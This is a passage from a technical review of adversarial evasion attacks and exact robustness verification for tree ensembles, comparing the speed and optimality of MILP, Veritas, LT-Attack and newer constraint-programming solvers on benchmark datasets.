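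| Attack | Model | Speedup, pruned | Speedup, mixed | Success rate of pruned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | XGBoost | 5.0 | 3.0 | 91% |
| MILP | Random forest | 7.4 | 4.2 | 91% |
| MILP | GROOT forest | 6.8 | 4.1 | 90% |
| Veritas | XGBoost | 4.3 | 2.3 | 92% |
| Veritas | Random forest | 11.4 | 2.7 | 89% |
| Veritas | GROOT forest | 16.0 | 5.8 | 89% |

The success rate is the share of inputs on which the pruned search succeeds, counting only inputs for which an adversarial example can be found on the full model. The method kept 17% of the features on average.

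Pruning sped up the attacks by 1.4 to 36 times, and mixed mode by 1.1 to 21 times. Both modes achieved their largest speedup with Veritas on a GROOT forest for Fashion-MNIST, where the time for 10,000 inputs fell from 32 minutes to 53 seconds with pruning and to 1.6 minutes in mixed mode. The first preprint of *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* reported speedups of up to 35 times, and 7.7 times on average. The preprint's statistical test used a general bound on the hypergeometric distribution, while the final version uses the distribution itself.

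Mixed mode speeds up Veritas on random forests much less than pruning alone would suggest. On a road-safety dataset, the pruned search was 33.5 times faster, and 11.6% of inputs fell back to the full model. If those inputs had taken an average amount of time, mixed mode would have been about 7 times faster, but it was only 3.1 times faster, so they must have taken about 2.5 times as long as the average input.

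The method works best on data with many features. Cascioli and colleagues found no consistent speedup on datasets with fewer than 25 features. Larger models may benefit more, since on MNIST the full search slowed more than the pruned search as the trees became deeper or more numerous. The largest models in that test had 100 trees, fewer than the 400 in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST model.

### Missed examples and timeouts

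The false negative rate averaged 7.5% and never exceeded 17.1%, well below the 25% limit. The highest rate was for Veritas on a random forest trained on the vehicle dataset. Another 15.6% of pruned searches in that setting ran out of time, so the pruned search missed about a third of the inputs that the full search could attack. Mixed mode recovered these inputs but saved little time, taking 39 minutes instead of 43.

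The full search had a limit of one minute per input and rarely reached it. The pruned search had a limit of 1 second with the MILP and 0.1 seconds with Veritas. With the MILP, 10% to 20% of pruned searches timed out on HIGGS, and at most 1% did on each of the other datasets. With Veritas, timeouts stayed below 1% on XGBoost but reached 15.6% on random forests and 12.3% on GROOT forests.

Each full run also had a total limit of six hours. The MILP exceeded it in five of 30 combinations of model and dataset, leaving up to 64% of the inputs untried, and Veritas exceeded it in two of 30. No pruned or mixed run reached the limit.

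The pruned search works best with an intermediate time limit. Using Veritas on a random forest for Fashion-MNIST, Cascioli and colleagues found that mixed mode was fastest with a limit of 0.01 seconds, at 3.2 times the speed of the full search. At 0.001 seconds, 24% of pruned searches timed out and the speedup fell to 2.8. At 1 second, only 1% timed out, but the speedup was just 1.1 because a few slow inputs used up the time saved.

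### The effect on distance

Mixed mode loses the MILP's main advantage, its guarantee of finding the nearest adversarial example. It accepts any example the pruned search finds within the budget, even if changing a fixed feature would give a closer one. On XGBoost models, the average L∞ distance rose from 0.006 to 0.020 on MNIST and from 0.018 to 0.038 on forest cover types.

The pruned search's average distance can also be misleadingly low. On the GROOT forest for road safety, it was 0.075, while the exact average was 0.092. For any given input, the pruned search cannot find an adversarial example closer than the exact minimum, so its lower average must come from leaving out inputs on which it failed.

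Veritas returns much larger distances because it maximises the score. On the MNIST XGBoost model, with a budget of 0.3, its full search returned an average distance of 0.289, almost 50 times the minimum. Pruning reduced the average to 0.253, since fixing most features leaves fewer ways to raise the score with large changes.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the attacks. Mixed mode and the full search find the same number of inputs with an adversarial example within the budget, but mixed mode overestimates the average distance to the nearest one. For adversarial training, Cascioli and colleagues recommend the pruned search because it produces many valid examples quickly. But they did not train a model on these examples, and training on examples that mostly change the same few features might leave the model vulnerable to changes in the others.

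### Use with leaf tuple search

Cascioli and colleagues tested pruning only with L∞ budgets and did not test it with LT-Attack. They expect pruning to help other attacks because it helped both the MILP and Veritas. They compared LT-Attack with Veritas only on full XGBoost models, where the two had the same success rate and Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster. These speeds are not directly comparable, because LT-Attack searches for the nearest adversarial example, while Veritas only has to find one within the budget.

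The proof for pruned trees also applies to LT-Attack, but LT-Attack's random starts would have to keep the fixed features at the victim's values, which could make an adversarial start harder to find. Pruning can also create new local minima. If only feature a is free in the example ensemble, every adversarial start lies in QRV. Pruning removes leaf U, so the search cannot reach QRU and stops at a distance of 5 instead of 2.

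## Distance from the optimum and running time on large models

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with four other attacks and with the exact solver on models of up to 1,000 trees. This is a single set of experiments by the inventors of LT-Attack, but they ran the exact solver on every model, so the results show how far each heuristic's answers are from the optimum.

### Models and test inputs

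The benchmark has three groups of models, all trained with XGBoost on features scaled from 0 to 1. The first is nine ordinary boosted models with 4 to 1,000 trees. The second is ten boosted models trained by the method of *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, which scores each split by how well it performs when an attacker can shift the inputs. Nine use the same datasets as the ordinary models, and the tenth uses production-line data from the manufacturer Bosch. The third group is nine random forests with trees of depth 4 to 8. These forests are not especially accurate, classifying 90.7% of test images correctly on MNIST and 82.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

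On ordinary boosted trees, the heuristics attacked 500 inputs per dataset, or the whole test set if it was smaller. The exact solver attacked the same number where it could, but under L∞ it attacked only 50 inputs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, forest cover types and HIGGS. On robust boosted trees, the heuristics attacked up to 5,000 inputs and the exact solver up to 1,000. The forest experiments used 100 inputs and the L1 experiments 50. Every attack ran with 20 threads, and the times below are averages per input.

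### The rival attacks

Two of the four competing attacks, SignOPT and HSJA (HopSkipJumpAttack), use only the predicted class. SignOPT searches for the direction in which the class boundary is nearest, using about 200 model queries per step to adjust that direction. HSJA moves along the boundary towards x0, using 100 to 632 queries per step to estimate the boundary's orientation. Cube, by Andriushchenko and Hein, uses the model's score. It moves a few random features to the edge of the allowed L∞ range and keeps the change if the score moves towards the other class. The fourth attack, Yang and colleagues' approximate region search, projects x0 onto boxes that contain training points.

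The table shows the average L∞ distances on ordinary boosted trees.

| Dataset | SignOPT | HSJA | Region search | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| Diabetes | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| ijcnn | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Web spam | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
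| Forest cover types | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| HIGGS | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.963 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| MNIST, all digits | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.983 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.607 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

LT-Attack came closest to the optimum on all nine datasets. Cube was usually second, but on the breast-cancer data its average perturbation was more than twice the minimum. On MNIST, LT-Attack took 0.24 seconds per input, SignOPT 3.7, region search 4.1 and Cube 4.4. HSJA's running time fluctuated, and the paper gives both 1.8 and 28.7 seconds. Region search was faster than LT-Attack on three datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, and MNIST 2s and 6s), but its results were further from the optimum.

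Some of LT-Attack's lead comes from its access to the trees, which three of its rivals lack. Some may also come from the number of starting points, since LT-Attack and Cube used 20 per input while SignOPT and HSJA used one. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave these four attacks between 1 and 40 starting points and two threads each. More starting points could produce closer adversarial examples, but running time grew in proportion. LT-Attack still found good examples with a few starting points and in much less time.

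LT-Attack's lead is smaller on robustly trained models. On the robust MNIST model, its average distance was 0.290, compared with 0.296 for Cube and an exact average of 0.270. On the robust breast-cancer model, SignOPT did slightly better than LT-Attack, with 0.403 against 0.404.

### Ratios and times under each distance

Each cell below gives LT-Attack's optimality ratio under L∞, computed from the average distances, followed by its time and the exact solver's time.

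| Dataset | Ordinary boosted trees | Robust boosted trees | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.06 (0.001 s, 0.013 s) | 1.01 (0.002 s, 0.010 s) | 1.02 (0.001 s, 0.008 s) |
| Diabetes | 1.05 (0.002 s, 0.084 s) | 1.01 (0.003 s, 0.039 s) | 1.08 (0.002 s, 0.054 s) |
| ijcnn | 1.06 (0.007 s, 6.6 s) | 1.14 (0.006 s, 4.2 s) | 1.00 (0.003 s, 0.34 s) |
| Web spam | 1.25 (0.051 s, 27.5 s) | 1.13 (0.031 s, 129 s) | 1.00 (0.023 s, 2.6 s) |
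| Forest cover types | 1.14 (0.038 s, 10 min) | 1.04 (0.047 s, 14 min) | 1.00 (0.037 s, 72 s) |
| HIGGS | 1.00 (0.036 s, 52 min) | 1.11 (0.050 s, 73 min) | 1.17 (0.011 s, 21 s) |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 1.49 (0.222 s, 28.7 s) | 1.06 (0.275 s, 177 s) | 1.07 (0.041 s, 0.34 s) |
| MNIST, all digits | 2.07 (0.237 s, 375 s) | 1.07 (0.234 s, 20 min) | 1.11 (0.056 s, 21 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.15 (0.370 s, 15 min) | 1.25 (0.412 s, 74 min) | 1.13 (0.084 s, 34 s) |

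On the robust Bosch model, the ratio was 1.43, and the times were 0.213 seconds and 237 seconds.

The next table gives the same figures under L2 and L1 for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary boosted, L2 | Ordinary boosted, L1 | Robust boosted, L2 | Random forests, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.01 (0.001 s, 0.011 s) | 1.00 (0.002 s, 0.012 s) | 1.01 (0.002 s, 0.011 s) | 1.03 (0.001 s, 0.008 s) |
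| Diabetes | 1.05 (0.003 s, 0.055 s) | 1.04 (0.003 s, 0.080 s) | 1.01 (0.005 s, 0.025 s) | 1.03 (0.003 s, 0.042 s) |
| ijcnn | 1.02 (0.010 s, 2.2 s) | 1.07 (0.008 s, 3.3 s) | 1.20 (0.006 s, 0.85 s) | 1.00 (0.003 s, 0.19 s) |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 1.34 (0.235 s, 2.5 s) | 1.38 (0.230 s, 2.5 s) | 1.27 (0.438 s, 25 s) | 1.07 (0.045 s, 0.071 s) |
| MNIST, all digits | 1.67 (0.243 s, 32.5 s) | 1.65 (0.267 s, 57 s) | 1.39 (0.291 s, 7 min) | 1.00 (0.057 s, 4.6 s) |
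| Fashion-MNIST | 1.49 (0.400 s, 49 s) | 1.44 (0.479 s, 70 s) | 1.33 (0.385 s, 231 s) | 1.00 (0.080 s, 7.4 s) |

On ordinary boosted trees, the ratio is within 7% of 1 for the three models with the fewest trees (breast cancer, diabetes and ijcnn) and is highest on images. The speed gap is largest on HIGGS, where LT-Attack takes 18 seconds to attack 500 inputs and the exact solver would need about 18 days.

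The exact solver's running time depends heavily on the choice of distance, while LT-Attack's changes little. On the ordinary MNIST model, the exact solver took 32.5 seconds under L2 and 375 seconds under L∞. LT-Attack's speedup over the exact solver under L∞ is therefore larger than an attacker would get under the other distances.

LT-Attack's answers are nearly optimal on random forests, but the exact solver is also fast on some of them. For the forest that separates 2s from 6s, the exact solver took 0.071 seconds under L2 and LT-Attack took 0.045, so there is little reason to use a heuristic there. Other forests are harder to solve exactly. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* solved the same exact formulation with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single core. Two kinds of robustly trained random forest gave the best accuracy under attack for their training time, but such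 models typically took a long time to verify. On ordinary forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9, solving time rose exponentially, or as a large power, with both depth and the number of trees.

The same study offers a faster way to estimate how large an attack has to be. It looked for the L∞ budget at which an attacker can fool a forest on 10% of the inputs it classifies correctly. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more hardly changed that budget, so a smaller forest could be used to estimate it. Using a tenth of the trees made the measurement from 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. The smaller forest's depth had to stay close to that of the full model, because deeper forests were often easier to fool.

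### How precise the ratios are

Zhang and colleagues appear to have computed the ratios from rounded distances, which matters most when the distances are small. On HIGGS, both averages round to 0.004, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to about 1.29 (0.0045 / 0.0035). The L1 distances on the same model are larger, at 0.016 for LT-Attack and 0.013 for the exact method, and their ratio is 1.23, so LT-Attack does miss the optimum on some HIGGS inputs. On web spam, where the L∞ averages are 0.001 and 0.0008, the true ratio could be as high as 2. The MNIST ratio of 2.07 is more reliable, since rounding alone could only put it between about 1.97 and 2.19.

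Another source of error is the small number of inputs that the exact solver attacked. For four of the ordinary boosted models, the L∞ ratio is an average over 500 inputs divided by an average over 50. If those 50 inputs lie closer to the class boundary than the rest, the ratio is too high. The L2 results on MNIST avoid this problem because both methods attacked 500 inputs, and the ratio there is still 1.67.

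An average can also be close to the optimum even when many individual answers are not. Suppose the minimum distances for two victims are 0.001 and 0.1, and an attack finds 0.005 and 0.1. The ratio of the averages is 0.0525/0.0505, or 1.04, although the distance found for the first victim is five times the minimum. Victims far from the boundary dominate the average, but those with tiny minimum distances matter most for finding a model's weak points. Pigmans' results for individual victims show how uneven LT-Attack's success can be.

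The benchmark also leaves out L0, and with it Kantchelian and colleagues' coordinate descent.

### Bracketing the exact answer

A verifier's lower bound and an attack's upper bound together bracket r* without the exact solver. Because the bounds hold for every input, they also hold for the averages. Zhang et al. ran the verifiers of Chen et al. and Wang et al. on the same models. The averages for the ordinary MNIST model follow.

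| Distance | Verifier's lower bound | Exact average | LT-Attack's average | Highest ratio the bounds allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 2.6 |
| L2 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.072 | 5.5 |
| L1 | 0.013 | 0.207 | 0.341 | 26 |

Under L∞, the bounds are close enough to be useful. They show that LT-Attack's average is at most 2.6 times the minimum, and the measured ratio is 2.07. Most of the gap between the bounds comes from the attack, since the exact average is much nearer to the lower bound.

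The bracket is almost uninformative under L1. The L1 and L2 lengths of a change are never smaller than its L∞ length, so the L∞ lower bound of 0.011 also holds for L1 and L2, and the verifier for those two distances barely improves on it.

Robust training makes the L∞ bracket much tighter. On the robust MNIST model, the lower bound is 0.255, the exact average 0.278 and LT-Attack's average 0.298, so the ratio can be at most 1.17.

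Bracketing the exact answer saves time only on large models. On the ordinary MNIST model under L∞, the verifier took 9.4 seconds per input and the exact solver took 375 seconds. On ijcnn, the verifier took 6.3 seconds and the exact solver 6.6, so an attacker might as well compute the exact answer. On the diabetes data, the verifier took 0.91 seconds, more than ten times as long as the exact solver.

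### How a heuristic can distort a comparison of models

People often attack two models to find out which is more robust. A heuristic gives a fair comparison if it overestimates r* by the same factor on both, but the tables show that this factor can differ a lot between models.

On MNIST, robust training raised LT-Attack's average L∞ distance from 0.029 to 0.290, a factor of 10. The exact average rose from 0.014 to 0.270, a factor of about 19. The two factors are related by

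measured gain = true gain × (ratio on the robust model / ratio on the ordinary model),

which gives 19.3 × 1.07/2.07 ≈ 10. LT-Attack found answers twice as far away as necessary on the ordinary model, which made that model look more robust than it was. The measured benefit of the training is therefore only about half the true one.

These four averages come from samples of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues also report results for the robust model at the sample sizes used for the ordinary one, 500 inputs for LT-Attack and 50 for the exact solver. LT-Attack's average then rises by a factor of 10, from 0.029 to 0.298, and the exact average by a factor of 20, from 0.014 to 0.278, so the distortion remains. The verifier also gives a rough check that doesn't depend on the 50 inputs. Over the 500 inputs, the true gain must lie between 0.255/0.029 and 0.298/0.011, or about 9 and 27.

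On ijcnn, comparing averages from samples of different sizes changes the conclusion. LT-Attack's average on the ordinary model was 0.033 over 500 inputs. On the robust model, it was 0.038 over 500 inputs and 0.025 over 5,000. Robust training therefore looks helpful when both averages use 500 inputs, but harmful when the robust model's average uses 5,000.

A heuristic attack can reverse the robustness ranking of two models. On Fashion-MNIST under L2, LT-Attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.073 for the ordinary boosted model and 0.066 for the random forest, which makes the boosted model look more robust. The exact averages are 0.049 and 0.066, so the forest's is a third larger. LT-Attack matched the exact average to three decimal places on the forest but overestimated it by 49% on the boosted model. The true ranking is not certain, because the forest's averages cover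 100 inputs and the boosted model's cover 500, but the heuristic and the exact solver clearly disagree.

An evaluator can guard against this by running the exact solver on a small sample of inputs for each model and comparing the ratios. If the ratios differ between models, the evaluator needs to correct the heuristic distances before using them to rank the models.

### Ensembles built for fast verification

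One way to avoid these problems is to train a model whose robustness is easy to compute exactly. The large-spread ensembles of Calzavara and colleagues keep thresholds on the same feature in different trees more than twice the attacker's budget apart. Under L∞, the check then works as follows:

1. In each tree, find the leaves that x0 can reach within the budget.
2. Among them, choose the leaf that moves the score furthest towards the other class.
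3. Add up the gains from all the trees and see whether the total is enough to change the class.

On an ordinary ensemble, this sum is only a bound, as in the simplest verifier of Chen and colleagues. On a large-spread ensemble, it is exact, because no feature has to meet the conditions of two trees at once, so one input can reach all the chosen leaves. Computing the sum takes time proportional to the number of nodes. On the example ensemble with a budget of 1.2, leaf U is the only new leaf within reach. Reaching it raises the score by 3, from −4 to −1, so x0 is safe.

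Under the other distances, the trees compete for a shared budget, and the attacker faces a knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues solve it by dynamic programming. For L0, let M(i, q) be the largest gain from the first i trees when at most q features change. Then

M(i, q) = max{ M(i − 1, q), max over leaves of [M(i − 1, q − cost) + gain] },

where the inner maximum runs over the leaves of tree i that cost at most q changed features. With m trees of depth D and a budget of k features, this takes time proportional to m × k × 2^D. For L1 and L2, the method first turns the costs into whole numbers. Rounding the costs down and the budget up can raise false alarms but never misses an attack.

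To train these models, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, another widely used boosting program. Once the modified version has split on a threshold, later trees can't use thresholds on the same feature that are too close to it. This can leave so few thresholds that training stops early. Even so, the models built for L∞ were as accurate as ordinary ones on two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and on web spam. The largest loss in accuracy was 3 percentage points, on web spam with L0 or L1 budgets.

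The time savings were often large. The table gives total times for 500 inputs on models of the same size. The baselines are SILVA for L∞ and Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP for L0. SILVA is an exact verifier that tracks which boxes of inputs can reach which leaves.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary ensemble, baseline | Large-spread ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, L∞ of 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
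| Web spam, L∞ of 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Web spam, L0 of 3 | 902 s | 2 s |
| MNIST, L∞ of 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |

The new method had no advantage on MNIST, where SILVA was already fast. On larger Fashion-MNIST models, the speedup grew to more than 400 times at 125 trees, even with the baselines limited to 30 seconds per input.

Exact verification also removes much of the uncertainty. For the ordinary web-spam model at a budget of 0.0008, SILVA timed out on so many inputs that the share of test inputs the model classifies correctly and robustly could be anywhere from 61% to 97%. For the large-spread model, that share is 96%.

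This check takes about 8 milliseconds per input, which is as fast as many heuristic attacks. But it determines only whether an attack exists within a given budget, and that budget can be no larger than the model's thresholds allow. It also doesn't help with models already in use.

### Newer exact solvers

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) makes exact search faster on ordinary ensembles by using constraint programming, in which a solver repeatedly removes values that can no longer be part of a solution. Its method, CPCF, gives each numerical feature one integer variable that identifies which interval between thresholds the feature lies in. In the example ensemble, feature a has three intervals (up to 4, from 4 to 7, and above 7), numbered 0 to 2, and feature b also has three. Choosing leaf Q requires a's interval number to be at least 1.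 The L1 distances to the three intervals are 0, 2 and 5 for a, and 0, 1 and 4 for b. The solver searches for the pair of intervals with the smallest total distance that gives a positive score, which is interval 1 for both features, at a distance of 3.

Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared CPCF with OCEAN, the exact MILP method for counterfactual explanations, on ten datasets. On random forests of 100 trees of depth 5 that average their trees' class probabilities, the median time per input under L1 distance ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for CPCF and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Much of the difference comes from setting up the problem, and the two methods took similar amounts of time when setup was excluded.

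CPCF also finds good answers sooner. An attacker who stops it early still has a valid adversarial example and a lower bound on r*, which LT-Attack does not provide.

Encoding the problem as MaxSAT works best on forests whose trees each cast one vote. MaxSAT is the problem of finding a true/false assignment that satisfies every compulsory clause and minimizes the total weight of the optional clauses it violates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, likewise describes constraint programming as the most versatile approach and MaxSAT as the best for voting forests. It finds that MILP remains competitive when the same setup is reused for many inputs and the features have a moderate number of thresholds.

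For data with few features, storing all the boxes in advance now works on much larger forests. *Counterfactual Maps* extends the tests to forests of 1,000 trees of depth 10. On the breast-cancer data, preparing the boxes for a forest of this size took 6,633 seconds, after which each exact answer took 34 milliseconds. For a smaller breast-cancer forest, with 100 trees of depth 5, preparation took 557 seconds and OCEAN took about 1.1 seconds per input, so storing the boxes saves time only after about 500 inputs.

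A newer version stops after a million boxes and leaves the rest of the input space unresolved. For each input, it finds the distance U to the nearest stored box of the target class and the distance L to the nearest unresolved region. If U is no larger than L, the answer is optimal, because nothing in the unresolved part can be closer. Otherwise, r* lies between L and U. On the example ensemble, if the method had stored PSU but not resolved QRU, it would bound r* between 2 and 4 under L∞. On the breast-cancer forest of 1,000 trees, this version cut the preparation time to 180 seconds and still proved every answer optimal.

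The same tests compared several heuristics with the optimum on forests of 100 trees of depth 5. LIRE's average distance was 1.1 to 3.4 times the minimum. The average for EECE, a newer method that combines LIRE's boxes with changes derived from individual leaves, was 1.0 to 2.3 times the minimum. Feature Tweak found no valid answer for 41% to 93% of inputs.

These results narrow the speed gap on tabular data, but it is unclear whether they extend to the hardest models in the 2020 benchmark. Neither study uses image data, and CPCF's experiments cover L0, L1 and L2 but not L∞, where the MILP was slowest.

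Exact solvers can also handle some fairly large boosted models when the attacker's options are limited. The intrusion detectors that Zaro tested include an XGBoost model with 300 trees of depth 8. When the budget rose from 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, a random forest still detected 99.3% of the attacks altered by Zaro's heuristic threshold search. The exact solver bounded the true rate between 98.8% and 99.3%, so the heuristic missed few evasions, if any. XGBoost detected 99.2% of the attacks altered by the heuristic, while the exact solver's range was 99.3% to 99.7%. An exact solver cannot find fewer evasions than a heuristic on the same inputs under the same rules, so the two tests must have differed slightly. Across all its runs, the solver left only 49 cases undecided.
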